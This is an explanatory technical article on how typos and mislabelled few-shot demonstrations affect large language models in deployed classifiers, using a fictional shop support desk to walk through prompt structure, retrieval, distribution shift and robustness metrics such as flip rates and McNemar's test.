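# How typos and flawed examples affect large language models in deployed systems

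## How a deployed language model gets its input

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software builds a reply by picking one piece after another. Researchers mostly test these models on clean text, and any worked examples in the tests are mostly correct. In deployed products, users type quickly and misspell words, and the examples that developers supply to show a model its task sometimes contain wrong answers. Both kinds of error reach the model through the prompt, the text it receives with each request.

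Take the support desk of an online shop. Customers write in, and a language model sorts each message into one of six categories: billing question, billing dispute, delivery, returns, account access and other. The team responsible for that category then answers. To help the model, the desk's software looks up the eight past messages most similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt, together with the categories that employees gave them. One morning this message arrives:

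> I was chraged twice for the order I placed on Monday. The second payment has left my acount and nobody answers the phone. Please refnud it as soon as possible.

The message has thirty words, three of them misspelt, and belongs under "billing dispute". The software finds eight past messages, one of which is in the wrong category. Its sender had complained that the shop took a subscription payment twice in a month, and an employee filed it under "billing question", which is next to "billing dispute" in the menu.

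The desk is fictional, but developers build similar systems. In *Classification with Claude*, a guide for users of Anthropic's Claude models, Doyle (2024) builds a sorter for insurance tickets. It has ten categories and includes up to five similar past tickets in each prompt, though the tickets are synthetic. *TickIt* (2025) describes a system that identifies which customer tickets a cloud platform should escalate. Its prompt combines a role for the model, a few worked examples and a structured output format. Mistakes in this work cost money. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) points out that a ticket in the wrong queue still needs a person to sort it, but later and with added rework. For illustration, Gupta sets the cost of a wrong route at five times the cost of having a person sort the ticket from the start.

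### Tokens and kinds of model

A model does not receive letters or whole words as such. A component called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare string breaks into several, so "chraged" usually reaches the model as different pieces from "charged". The model then works token by token. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, a survey, write the probability of a whole text as a product in which each token depends on all the tokens before it:

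p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Everything earlier in the prompt can therefore influence the answer, including a typo or a wrong label a long way back.

Training sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn input into probabilities. Pre-training on a very large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most products use a model that has been trained further. Luo and colleagues describe instruction tuning as training a model on instructions, queries and answers from many tasks, which enables it to follow instructions for new tasks. A reasoning model has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

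In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all three kinds of model as one family. Olmo 3 Base is the foundation, Olmo 3 Instruct gives short and direct replies, and Olmo 3 Think generates a thinking trace before its final answer. The kinds are less distinct than they were, however, because the middle stage of the base model's training already includes instruction data and thinking traces. Findings on the base models of 2020 may therefore not apply to a base model of 2025.

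A reasoning model does not always reason. As of June 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*, describes the amount of reasoning as a setting and lists classification among the common uses for the value "none". For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises trying "low" first. When the model does reason, developers cannot see the raw reasoning tokens through OpenAI's API. A support desk could therefore run a recent reasoning model with reasoning switched off, and a robustness test at a high setting would be weak evidence of how the model performs there.

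### The parts of a prompt

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, another guide for developers, lists four sections that a developer's message usually has: the assistant's identity, instructions, examples of inputs with the desired outputs, and context (any further information the model may need). The user's request comes in a separate message, which has lower priority than the developer's.

At the support desk, the instruction lists the six categories and requires exactly one as the answer. The eight past messages with their categories are the demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs that show the model the task. The new message is the user's request. A developer writes the instruction once and can proofread it, but nobody proofreads the demonstrations or the request, because customers wrote the messages and employees categorized the past ones while doing other work.

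In-context learning is doing a task from demonstrations in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the idea widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. They contrasted it with fine-tuning, which updates the weights and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. They also established the terms researchers still use. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has several. When the number matters, researchers write k-shot for k demonstrations, so the support desk uses 8-shot prompting.

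Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. OpenAI now lists context windows from the low hundreds of thousands of tokens up to a million, so developers can largely choose how many demonstrations to include. Gupta's few-shot prompts contain 24 demonstrations, three for each of eight categories.

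Because the weights stay fixed, a wrong label in a demonstration can affect only the requests whose prompts contain it. A wrong label in fine-tuning data is harder to get rid of because its influence stays in the weights for every later request. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations in its prompt or recognises one from its training. A wrong label in a prompt should do more harm if the model is learning the task, because it then relies more on the labels.

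### The prompt as a formula

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, write a k-shot prompt P as a chain of text segments. With x for the new input, it reads:

P = I ⊕ π(x₁, y₁) ⊕ π(x₂, y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ π(xₖ, yₖ) ⊕ π(x, ∗)

I is the instruction, and ⊕ means that one segment follows another. Each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a demonstration, an input with its label. The template π turns a pair into text and sets the words that stand for each label. At the support desk, π might print "Message:", then the customer's words, then "Category:" and the label. For the new message, the template stops after "Category:", and the star marks the gap the model has to fill. A zero-shot prompt omits the k pairs.

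Real prompts do not always follow this order. Doyle's template puts the new ticket before the demonstrations and ends with a line about the answer's format.

To read the answer, researchers often compare the probabilities of the permitted labels and take the highest:

ŷ = arg max p(y | P; θ), over all labels y in the set Y

Here θ is the model's weights and Y is the set of six categories. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) use the same rule for zero-shot and k-shot prompts, except that only the k-shot probability is conditioned on demonstrations. A label of several tokens gets its probability from the product given earlier, so "billing dispute" and "billing question" can have different probabilities even if they share their first token.

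Suppose the model gives "billing dispute" a probability of 0.55, "billing question" 0.35, and the other four categories 0.10 combined, so its answer is "billing dispute". An error in the prompt could lower the first probability to 0.48 and raise the second to 0.42 without changing the answer, but a slightly larger shift would send the message to the wrong team. The final label may therefore not show that an error affected the model, and when the top two probabilities are already close, a small shift is enough to change the label.

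The ticket sorters above instead let the model write its answer as text, and ordinary code extracts the label. Doyle's code takes the text between two category tags. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a developer's guide from the company behind Claude, uses a prompt that requires a written justification, followed by the label in its own tag. If the code finds no such tag, it records an empty label. Gupta asks for the label in JSON, a structured data format, and counts an answer as wrong if the JSON is unreadable or the label is not on the list, so a formatting error lowers the score as much as a misclassified ticket does.

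### Two kinds of retrieval

Systems such as the support desk use retrieval-augmented prompting. For each request, software searches a store of labelled examples or documents for related material and places what it finds in the prompt, so the demonstrations vary from request to request.

Example retrieval fetches labelled examples to use as demonstrations. Luo and colleagues recount that early work on in-context learning used one fixed set for each task, which researchers wrote by hand or drew at random from training data. A retriever instead selects a new set for each input, usually the most similar examples, though some retrievers also aim for variety. Anthropic suggests this for desks whose requests are too varied for a single prompt to hold enough examples.

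With retrieval, the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) in the formula depend on x. A typo in the new message can therefore affect the output both directly and by changing which demonstrations are chosen. Retrieval also changes how often a wrong label appears in prompts. The misfiled complaint would be in every prompt the desk sends if it were part of a fixed set, but in a store of thousands of past messages it appears only when a similar complaint comes in. Those are also the requests for which its label is most likely to mislead the model.

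Document retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches passages that may contain the answer. If the shop also wanted a model to draft replies, its software could search the help pages for the refund policy and put the relevant paragraphs in the prompt. These passages have no labels, but they can still be outdated or irrelevant, and a misspelt query can cause the search to miss the right page. The name RAG is used loosely, and Doyle also applies it to example retrieval.

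### Two kinds of retriever

Either store needs a retriever, the component that ranks its contents against the request. Keyword retrievers count shared words. The standard one is BM25, which scores a stored text d against a query q by adding up a contribution from each query word t:

score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, d) · (a + 1) / [ f(t, d) + a · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the stored text. The factor idf(t) is larger for words that appear in fewer stored texts, so "refund" gets more weight than "the". |d| is the length of the text, and L is the average length in the store. The constant a limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and b sets how much the formula lowers the scores of long texts. If a word does not occur in the stored text, f(t, d) is zero and the word adds nothing to the score. In a plain BM25 search, "refnud" therefore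 has no effect unless a stored text contains the same typo.

Dense retrievers compare meanings, or try to. A separate neural network converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a point in space, and texts with similar content should land near each other. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

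The similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Doyle's sorter computes embeddings for its 68 labelled tickets in advance and converts each new ticket in the same way. It then discards every stored ticket with a similarity below 0.75 and uses the five most similar of the rest as demonstrations. A new ticket unlike any stored one gets fewer demonstrations, or none. The company Inngest searches its past support tickets by embedding because this also finds cases where an earlier customer described the same problem in other words.

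A typo affects a dense retriever less abruptly than a keyword retriever. The misspelt message still gets an embedding, but a somewhat different one, and the size of the change depends on the embedding network. Yu and colleagues use both kinds of retriever, with BM25 for keywords and SBERT and Instructor for embeddings.

### Where errors enter

The support desk offers at least six places for something to go wrong.

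| Place | Where the error comes from | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The developer | The instruction defines "billing dispute" differently from the way employees use it |
| New message | The customer | "chraged", "acount" and "refnud" |
| Search | The retriever, working from a misspelt query | Complaints about double charges drop out of the eight, and less relevant messages take their place |
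| Text of the demonstrations | Earlier customers | The stored messages contain typos of their own |
| Labels of the demonstrations | Employees | A complaint about a double payment stands under "billing question" |
| Reading of the answer | The code that extracts the label | The model writes "refund request", which is not one of the six categories |

The typos in the new message and the wrong label in the store arise independently, but they can interact. The typos affect which eight messages the search returns, and so whether the misfiled complaint is among them. If the customer had spelt everything correctly, another message might have taken the eighth place, and the wrong label would never have reached the model. Typos can just as easily keep a mislabelled message out of the results. An experiment that adds typos to the new message but keeps the demonstrations fixed cannot detect either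 effect.

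## What "out-of-distribution" means for a language model

An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different statistical population than the data a model learned from. Typos and wrong labels can both make an input out-of-distribution, but they change different things, and a model should respond to them differently.

### Two ways for data to shift

A distribution assigns a probability to every pair of an input x and a label y. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on new data, splits that probability into two factors:

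p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs turn up and how often. The factor p(y | x) gives the probability of each label for a given input, so it describes the task. When only p(x) changes, researchers call it covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where a cat is still labeled a cat. When only p(y | x) changes, the review calls it label shift or concept shift. Its example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but not about mascara. If both factors change, the review calls it full shift.

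Other authors use these names differently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" to mean that some labels become more or less common, as when half of a month's messages suddenly concern deliveries. "Concept shift" is therefore the safer name for a change in p(y | x).

Typos are a covariate shift. The customer who wrote "chraged" meant "charged", and the message belongs under "billing dispute" with either spelling. To put this exactly, let x̃ be the message as typed and x the message as intended. If the category depends only on what the customer meant, then

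p(y | x̃) = Σ p(y | x) · p(x | x̃), over all messages x that the customer could have intended

"Chraged" has one plausible original, "charged", so the sum reduces to p(y | x) and the task stays the same. "My refund has now arrived" could be correct as written, or it could be a one-letter typo for "My refund has not arrived". If one in ten customers who send that sentence meant "not", even the best possible sorter that sees only this text will misfile their complaints.

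Mislabelled demonstrations resemble concept shift. Suppose three of the eight past messages in the support desk's prompt report a double charge, and one of the three is the misfiled complaint. In the prompt, two thirds of double charges are labelled billing disputes, whereas under the shop's rules all of them should be. But the rules have not changed, so neither has the correct category for the new message. Because demonstrations are part of the prompt, the review's notation treats in-context learning as a case with an empty training set, so a wrong label counts as an irregularity in the input.

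A model should give the same answer with and without a harmless typo, but this rule doesn't extend to labels. If the shop had decided to file double subscription payments under "billing question", the same demonstration would be correct and the model should follow it. The prompt may not contain enough information to tell a mistake from a new convention. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the general point that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

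Work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs often uses the term in another sense. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most of that work tries to detect inputs whose true label is not among those in the training data, such as a picture of a horse given to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. A misspelt billing complaint would not be out-of-distribution in this sense if the training data already had a label for billing complaints.

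### Outside which distribution?

According to the same survey, the distribution has to suit the application. A deployed language model has at least three candidate distributions: its pre-training text, the benchmark researchers test it on, and the traffic of the system it runs in. Typos may be rare in the benchmark but common in the other two.

The clean text of benchmarks resembles edited prose, which contains very few misspellings. *Summary*, a post to the Corpora mailing list, cites two older error rates. Church and Gale (1991) gave a rate of one error per 2,000 words for the Associated Press, without citing a source, and Mitton (1987) reported 25 per 1,000, fifty times as many, in handwritten essays by secondary school pupils. The complaint about the double charge has three errors in thirty words, which is four times the rate in those essays.

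*PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers had written into their code, gives a partial measure of how common typos are in deployed systems. A spellchecker flagged close to 28,000 possible errors, and 16,989 remained after capitalized words and words with underscores were removed. Two authors checked 200 of these by hand and judged only 33 to 40% to be real errors. At that rate, the whole collection has about one typo for every eight prompts, so many developers evidently do not proofread their prompts. The figure does not cover what customers type, which probably contains more errors.

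Pre-training text includes much unedited writing from the web. In *Orthographic Errors in Web Pages*, Ringlstetter, Schulz and Mihov (2006) collected English and German pages through search engines and found that some were flawless and a few were too garbled to use. They sorted the errors into typing slips, spelling mistakes due to limited knowledge of the language, character-encoding errors and text-scanning errors. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) compared successive versions of Wikipedia articles and extracted 9,370 English misspellings that editors had corrected. Neither study gives the typo rate in a model's training data, because developers filter web text before they use it.

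Adding typos to a benchmark shifts the test inputs away from the original benchmark, but it may bring them closer to the messages customers send to a deployed system. If customers routinely misspell words, the clean benchmark is unrepresentative, and a high score on it measures performance on messages the system seldom receives.

Researchers often cannot compare their tests with the pre-training text. In the 2022 review, "assumed shift" means that a study takes a difference between training and test data for granted. The review mentions BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for language models. Some of these tasks are meant to measure generalization, although the tested models' training data is not public. The first out-of-distribution tests of ChatGPT, from 2023, have the same problem, because outsiders could not check whether the samples were new to ChatGPT. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues,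 2023) nevertheless cites such work as evidence that the models of the time were not robust to out-of-distribution samples.

### Levels of corruption

"Typo" covers only some of the ways in which text can go wrong. It helps to sort errors by the unit they affect.

| Level | What changes | Example from a customer | When the correct category could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Letters within a word | "refnud" | The result is another word, such as "now" for "not" |
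| Word | Whole words are missing, repeated or wrong | "I was charged for the order", without "twice" | The missing word carried the complaint |
| Grammar and word order | Endings, articles, agreement, sequence | "I was charge two time for order" | The sequence showed who paid whom |
| Format | Capitals, spacing, punctuation, line breaks | "PLEASE REFUND IT" | Hardly ever |

At the character level, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists four core types of typo: replacement, insertion, deletion and transposition. "Acount" is a deletion, and "chraged" and "refnud" are transpositions. Format errors are often invisible. PromptSet found that a large portion of its prompts ended in stray spaces, tabs or line breaks. OpenAI's documentation warned that these could lead to poor tokenization.

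Published classifications do not always match this one. Zhu and colleagues also have character and word levels, but their sentence level consists of irrelevant additions, such as a repeated "and true is true". Their semantic level consists of prompts they wrote in six other languages and translated into English. Studies also group errors from different levels under one name, so two figures for "5% typos" may refer to different errors.

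### Hard cases

"Teh" is such a common typo that it has almost certainly appeared many times in a model's training data. It is out-of-distribution only relative to a clean benchmark. Ringlstetter and colleagues' careful count of web errors missed it because they left words of four letters or fewer out of their error dictionaries. They also left out misspellings that happen to form a correct word.

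Such real-word errors change a word's characters but produce another valid word. In "I have just signed the from", every word is ordinary, and only the combination is odd. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that only 0.12% of distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, can become another word when their inner letters are rearranged. They then hid such words in their sentences and had BERT, an older language model that fills gaps in text, choose between the candidates. BERT chose correctly in 96.58% of cases.

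If all the letters of a word can move, the share of ambiguous words rises to 1.27%, including very frequent words such as "how", "who" and "with". The 13,904 ambiguous words occur 2,567 times each on average, or about 36 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. BERT again chose correctly in 97% of cases, but with the rest of the sentence intact. In a fully scrambled message, the context is scrambled too. Scrambling therefore changes p(x) drastically and can also make p(y | x̃) less certain, because some messages no longer have a single plausible original.

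Second-language writing is better described as a separate domain than as "noise". The 2022 review already treats texts from different language communities, such as Standard American English and African-American English, as separate domains. A customer who leaves out articles usually does so throughout, which makes their writing a variety of English with its own regularities. For spelling, *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) cites earlier findings that second-language writers make more errors than native speakers but spread them similarly across types. A shop with customers in many countries receives second-language writing routinely.

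A demonstration without errors can also be out-of-distribution. If the shop's support desk borrowed correctly labelled messages from a software company, those messages would differ from the ones the shop receives, which is covariate shift. The software company might also label some messages by different rules, which would add concept shift for those messages.

### The argument from unfamiliarity

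People usually expect typos to hurt a language model's performance because typos make text less like the training text, and models do worse on unfamiliar text. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) supports the claim about unfamiliar text with results from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, on which models trained in one domain consistently scored lower in others. Those models had a clearly bounded training domain, but *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says the boundary between inside and outside has become "blurry" for models trained on text from across the web.

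The web contains many errors, so the claim that typos are unlike the training text is even weaker. A misspelt message is not out-of-distribution just because that exact message is absent from the training text, since most correctly spelt thirty-word messages are absent too.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested the claim by training a model for which typos really were new. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, from scratch on children's stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain almost no misspellings. The model read the text letter by letter, so a typo could not change how a tokenizer split the words. They then inserted typos and observed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads.

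To interpret the activations, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Their energy score combines two signs of unfamiliarity. With h for the activation and ĥ for the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the score is:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

The first term measures the reconstruction error relative to s, the median error on the training data. In the second term, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it is active. A feature active in half of the examples adds nothing, while one active in 1% of them has a weight of about 4.6.

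With typos in half of the words, the small model's mean score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. The number of active features grew almost linearly with the typo rate and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. Suresh and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary pre-trained model from 2024. Its score also rose, from 771.8 to 858.9 with typos in 80% of the words, but the scores for clean and misspelt stories overlapped more than in the small model. The researchers conclude that typos are less out-of-distribution for Llama, whose training data probably contained many. This fits the finding that models handle human-like typos better than random ones. However, Suresh and colleagues did not count the typos in Llama's training data. The autoencoder for Llama was also trained on real chat conversations, so its training data may have included misspellings too.

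Despite Llama's greater familiarity with typos, its accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos. The accuracy of a newer reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking-nano, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points at a typo rate of 5% and only another 6 between 5% and 75%. If unfamiliarity were the main cause and grew with the typo rate as steadily as it did in the small model, most of the loss should have come at the higher rates.

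Models that have seen more text do not always handle typos better, either. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned nine older models on uncorrupted examples and then tested them with typos. The mT5 family, which had seen by far the most text, lost the least performance on average. But Falcon and BLOOM lost more than two much smaller BERT-type models that had seen less text. For all nine, the typos were new relative to the fine-tuning data, whatever the models had seen earlier in training.

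Replacing words with other familiar, correctly spelt words can reduce a model's accuracy more than misspellings do. Zhu and colleagues searched for small changes to the instruction that would make a model fail. Across six models from 2023 or earlier, misspellings lowered accuracy by 17 to 21% relative to clean prompts, while replacing words with synonyms or similar words lowered it by 31 to 33%. The researchers selected the most harmful changes they could find, so these figures overstate the effect of accidental errors. Some replacements may also have altered the meaning slightly.

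## How sensitivity to errors is measured

Typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 15.7 points, or 23.5% of its clean score. Zhu and colleagues reported the losses from misspelt instructions as percentages of the clean score, so only the second figure is directly comparable with theirs. Several other measures are in use, and a result that looks harmless on one can look serious on another.

### One test, several numbers

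Suppose the shop tests its message sorter on 1,000 past messages whose correct categories it knows. The model sorts each message twice, once with correct spelling and once with typos.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong on clean text | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Let A be the accuracy on clean messages and A′ the accuracy on messages with typos. N is the number of items, b the number that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right. Then:

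absolute drop = A − A′ = (b − c) / N = (50 − 30) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

relative drop = (A − A′) / A = 0.02 / 0.90 = 2.2%

prediction flips = b + c = 50 + 30 = 80, or 8% of all items

correct answers lost = b / (N · A) = 50 / 900 = 5.6%

The relative drop is smaller than the share of correct answers lost because it subtracts the 30 accidental corrections from the 50 new mistakes. Those corrections don't help a customer whose complaint went to the wrong team.

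Nobody can work out the flips from the two accuracies. With 900 and 880 right answers, there are 20 flips if the typos only do damage. There are 220 if all 100 wrong answers become right and 120 right ones become wrong. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a study of compressed models, links the two measures through the share of flips that are gains, here 30/80 or 0.375:

change in accuracy = flips · (2 · share of gains − 1) / N = 80 · (0.75 − 1) / 1,000 = −0.02

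Accuracy stays the same when as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that these changes nearly cancelled out when they stored models' weights with fewer bits to save memory. Accuracy moved by 0 to 2% across seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. They had expected more losses than gains, since a right answer can change to any of several wrong options, while a wrong answer must change to the only right one. But the models were less sure of their wrong answers. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. In one compressed version, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

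Studies define "flip" differently. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another; including them would have raised their counts by 20 to 40%. *Are You Sure?* (2023), a study of whether models abandon an answer when a user questions it, counts every change. The narrower count fits the support desk, where a misrouted message causes about the same trouble whichever wrong team receives it.

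A low flip rate is also easier for an accurate model to achieve. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which reorders the options of multiple-choice questions, accuracy sets an upper limit on the flip rate because a model that is nearly always right can rarely change its answer. Below that limit, accuracy does not determine the flip rate. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared differently worded prompts for Llama 3 70B on a medical task, and prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates.

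### Attack success and the worst case

The numbers above compare the clean text with one misspelt version of it. Software such as the typo generator MulTypo can produce many versions of the same message, and each would give a slightly different result. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark that includes typos, therefore reports the largest drop within a group of disturbances. With A(v) for the accuracy on version v:

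largest drop = A − min A(v), over all versions v

Another measure is the range, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst versions. A stricter measure counts an item as right only if the model gets every version of it right. The resulting accuracy can never be higher than accuracy on the worst single version, and it is lower when the model gets some items right in that version but wrong in another.

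Studies of adversarial errors usually give an attack success rate:

attack success rate = items right on clean text that the attack turns wrong / items right on clean text

If the attacker has one random try per message, the attack success rate is the 5.6% from the example. Real attackers keep trying until something works. If each of ten tries independently broke 5.6% of the right answers, about 44% (1 − (1 − 0.056)¹⁰) would break at least once. The true figure would be lower, because the same fragile messages would fail repeatedly, but it would still grow with the number of tries. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the number of tries and the changes they allowed.

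### Testing whether a drop is real

A drop of 2 points on 1,000 messages could be due to chance. Because the model sorted the same messages twice, the right check is a paired one, McNemar's test. It ignores the 920 messages that were right both times or wrong both times. If typos made no difference to accuracy, each of the other 80 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the numbers of each should be close to 40. In the form that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses to compare prompts on the same programming problems, the test statistic is:

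χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

With one degree of freedom, values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Here the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone, is 0.025. A more cautious version of the test first subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c, which gives 19² / 80 = 4.5 and a p-value of 0.034. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version. When b and c are small, researchers can calculate the p-value exactly by treating each item counted in b or c as a fair coin toss, which gives 0.033 for the 80 items here. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) does this for an example with only nine such items.

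The drop is probably real under all three versions. Someone who treated the two runs as separate samples of 1,000 messages would get a p-value of 0.15 and might dismiss the same drop as noise. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared the paired and unpaired approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many test items as the paired one.

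By Kotawala's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point drop with this many flips requires about 1,560 messages, more than 1.5 times as many as the shop used. A smaller test would often miss the drop, so passing the test once does not mean that the test set was large enough.

McNemar's test only compares the number of losses with the number of gains. With 40 of each, χ² would be zero even though 80 answers had changed. The test also can't separate the effect of typos from the randomness in how software picks a model's words. If the shop ran the clean messages a second time and 60 answers flipped, most of the original 80 flips would probably have nothing to do with spelling. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, current closed models other than GPT-6 Luna changed their answers about as often when they got the identical question again as when the options came in a new order. GPT-6 Luna changed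 its answers clearly more often after reordering.

### Unstable answers behind a stable score

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, built a control for this randomness into their measure. They placed meaningless text before benchmark questions and recorded the effect on each question. They made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from pseudo-words, which were random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm", and removed anything resembling a common English word. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and two open-ended ones, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 500 from each of the others.

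Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts, so both conditions had 20 trials. Let s(i, 0) be the probability that the model answers question i correctly without added text, and s(i, j) the probability with text j. For M texts and N questions, the measures are:

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σ s(i, j) − s(i, 0), summed over the texts j

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|, summed over the questions i

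The average of Δᵢ, without the absolute value, is the change in accuracy. Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the worst Δᵢ. If the model in the shop's test had given every answer with certainty, and the test had used one misspelt version of each question, instability would equal the flip rate of 8%. Worst-tail degradation would be 50%, because half of the 100 worst questions went from right to wrong and the others did not change.

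Random variation inflates both measures. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 20 trials will differ by about 12.5 points on average, and taking the absolute value makes every such difference count as instability. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a null experiment, which simulates the real one as if the added text had no effect. For each question, they drew one simulated baseline and ten simulated text groups from the answers given without added text, then calculated both measures as usual. They did this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result from the real one. GPT-5.5 had a raw instability of 4.6% on MMLU-Pro, and subtracting the null experiment's 2.2 points gives the reported value of 2.4%.

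The corrected results for MMLU-Pro, in percent or percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
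| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The last two models ran at their lowest reasoning setting and the others without reasoning. The clearest case is GPT-4.1, which lost almost 20 points on its worst tenth of the questions even though its overall accuracy did not change. Across all four benchmarks, the highest instability was 13.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA-Diamond, where the meaningless text raised its accuracy by 8.5 points. Mistral Large 3 had the largest loss on its worst tenth of the questions, 53.2 points on the same benchmark. Overall accuracy sometimes fell too, by 5.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA.

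Using the same trials to pick the worst questions and to measure them exaggerates the damage, so the researchers also picked the questions with half of the trials and measured them with the other half. The damage on the worst questions persisted, at 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 points for Mistral Large 3 on MMLU-Pro.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, while the correlation between two halves of one model's trials averaged 0.73, so noise cannot explain the lack of agreement between models. Questions on which GPT-5.4 was already unsure tended to change more, though not in a predictable direction. One change came from a basic arithmetic error. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 first gave the wrong option, 19, both with and without the pseudo-words. Without them, it then calculated 20 and corrected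 itself, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19.

Reasoning made models less sensitive to errors. Both measures fell sharply when GPT-5.4 went from no reasoning to low effort, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss any further. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%. Training sometimes increased instability. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, fine-tuning on example conversations increased it substantially but barely changed accuracy.

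These percentages measure the effect of pseudo-words placed before the question, so they do not estimate the effect of typos. Pseudo-words leave the question intact, whereas typos damage the text the model has to understand and can remove information from it. Typos may therefore produce fewer accidental gains. The added text was also very long, although even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect. The finding that accuracy can stay stable while many answers change does carry over to typos, and the null experiment works just as well for them. However, the definition averages over the ten texts before taking the absolute value, so a question that one misspelling helps and another harms can appear stable.

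### Two measures for demonstrations

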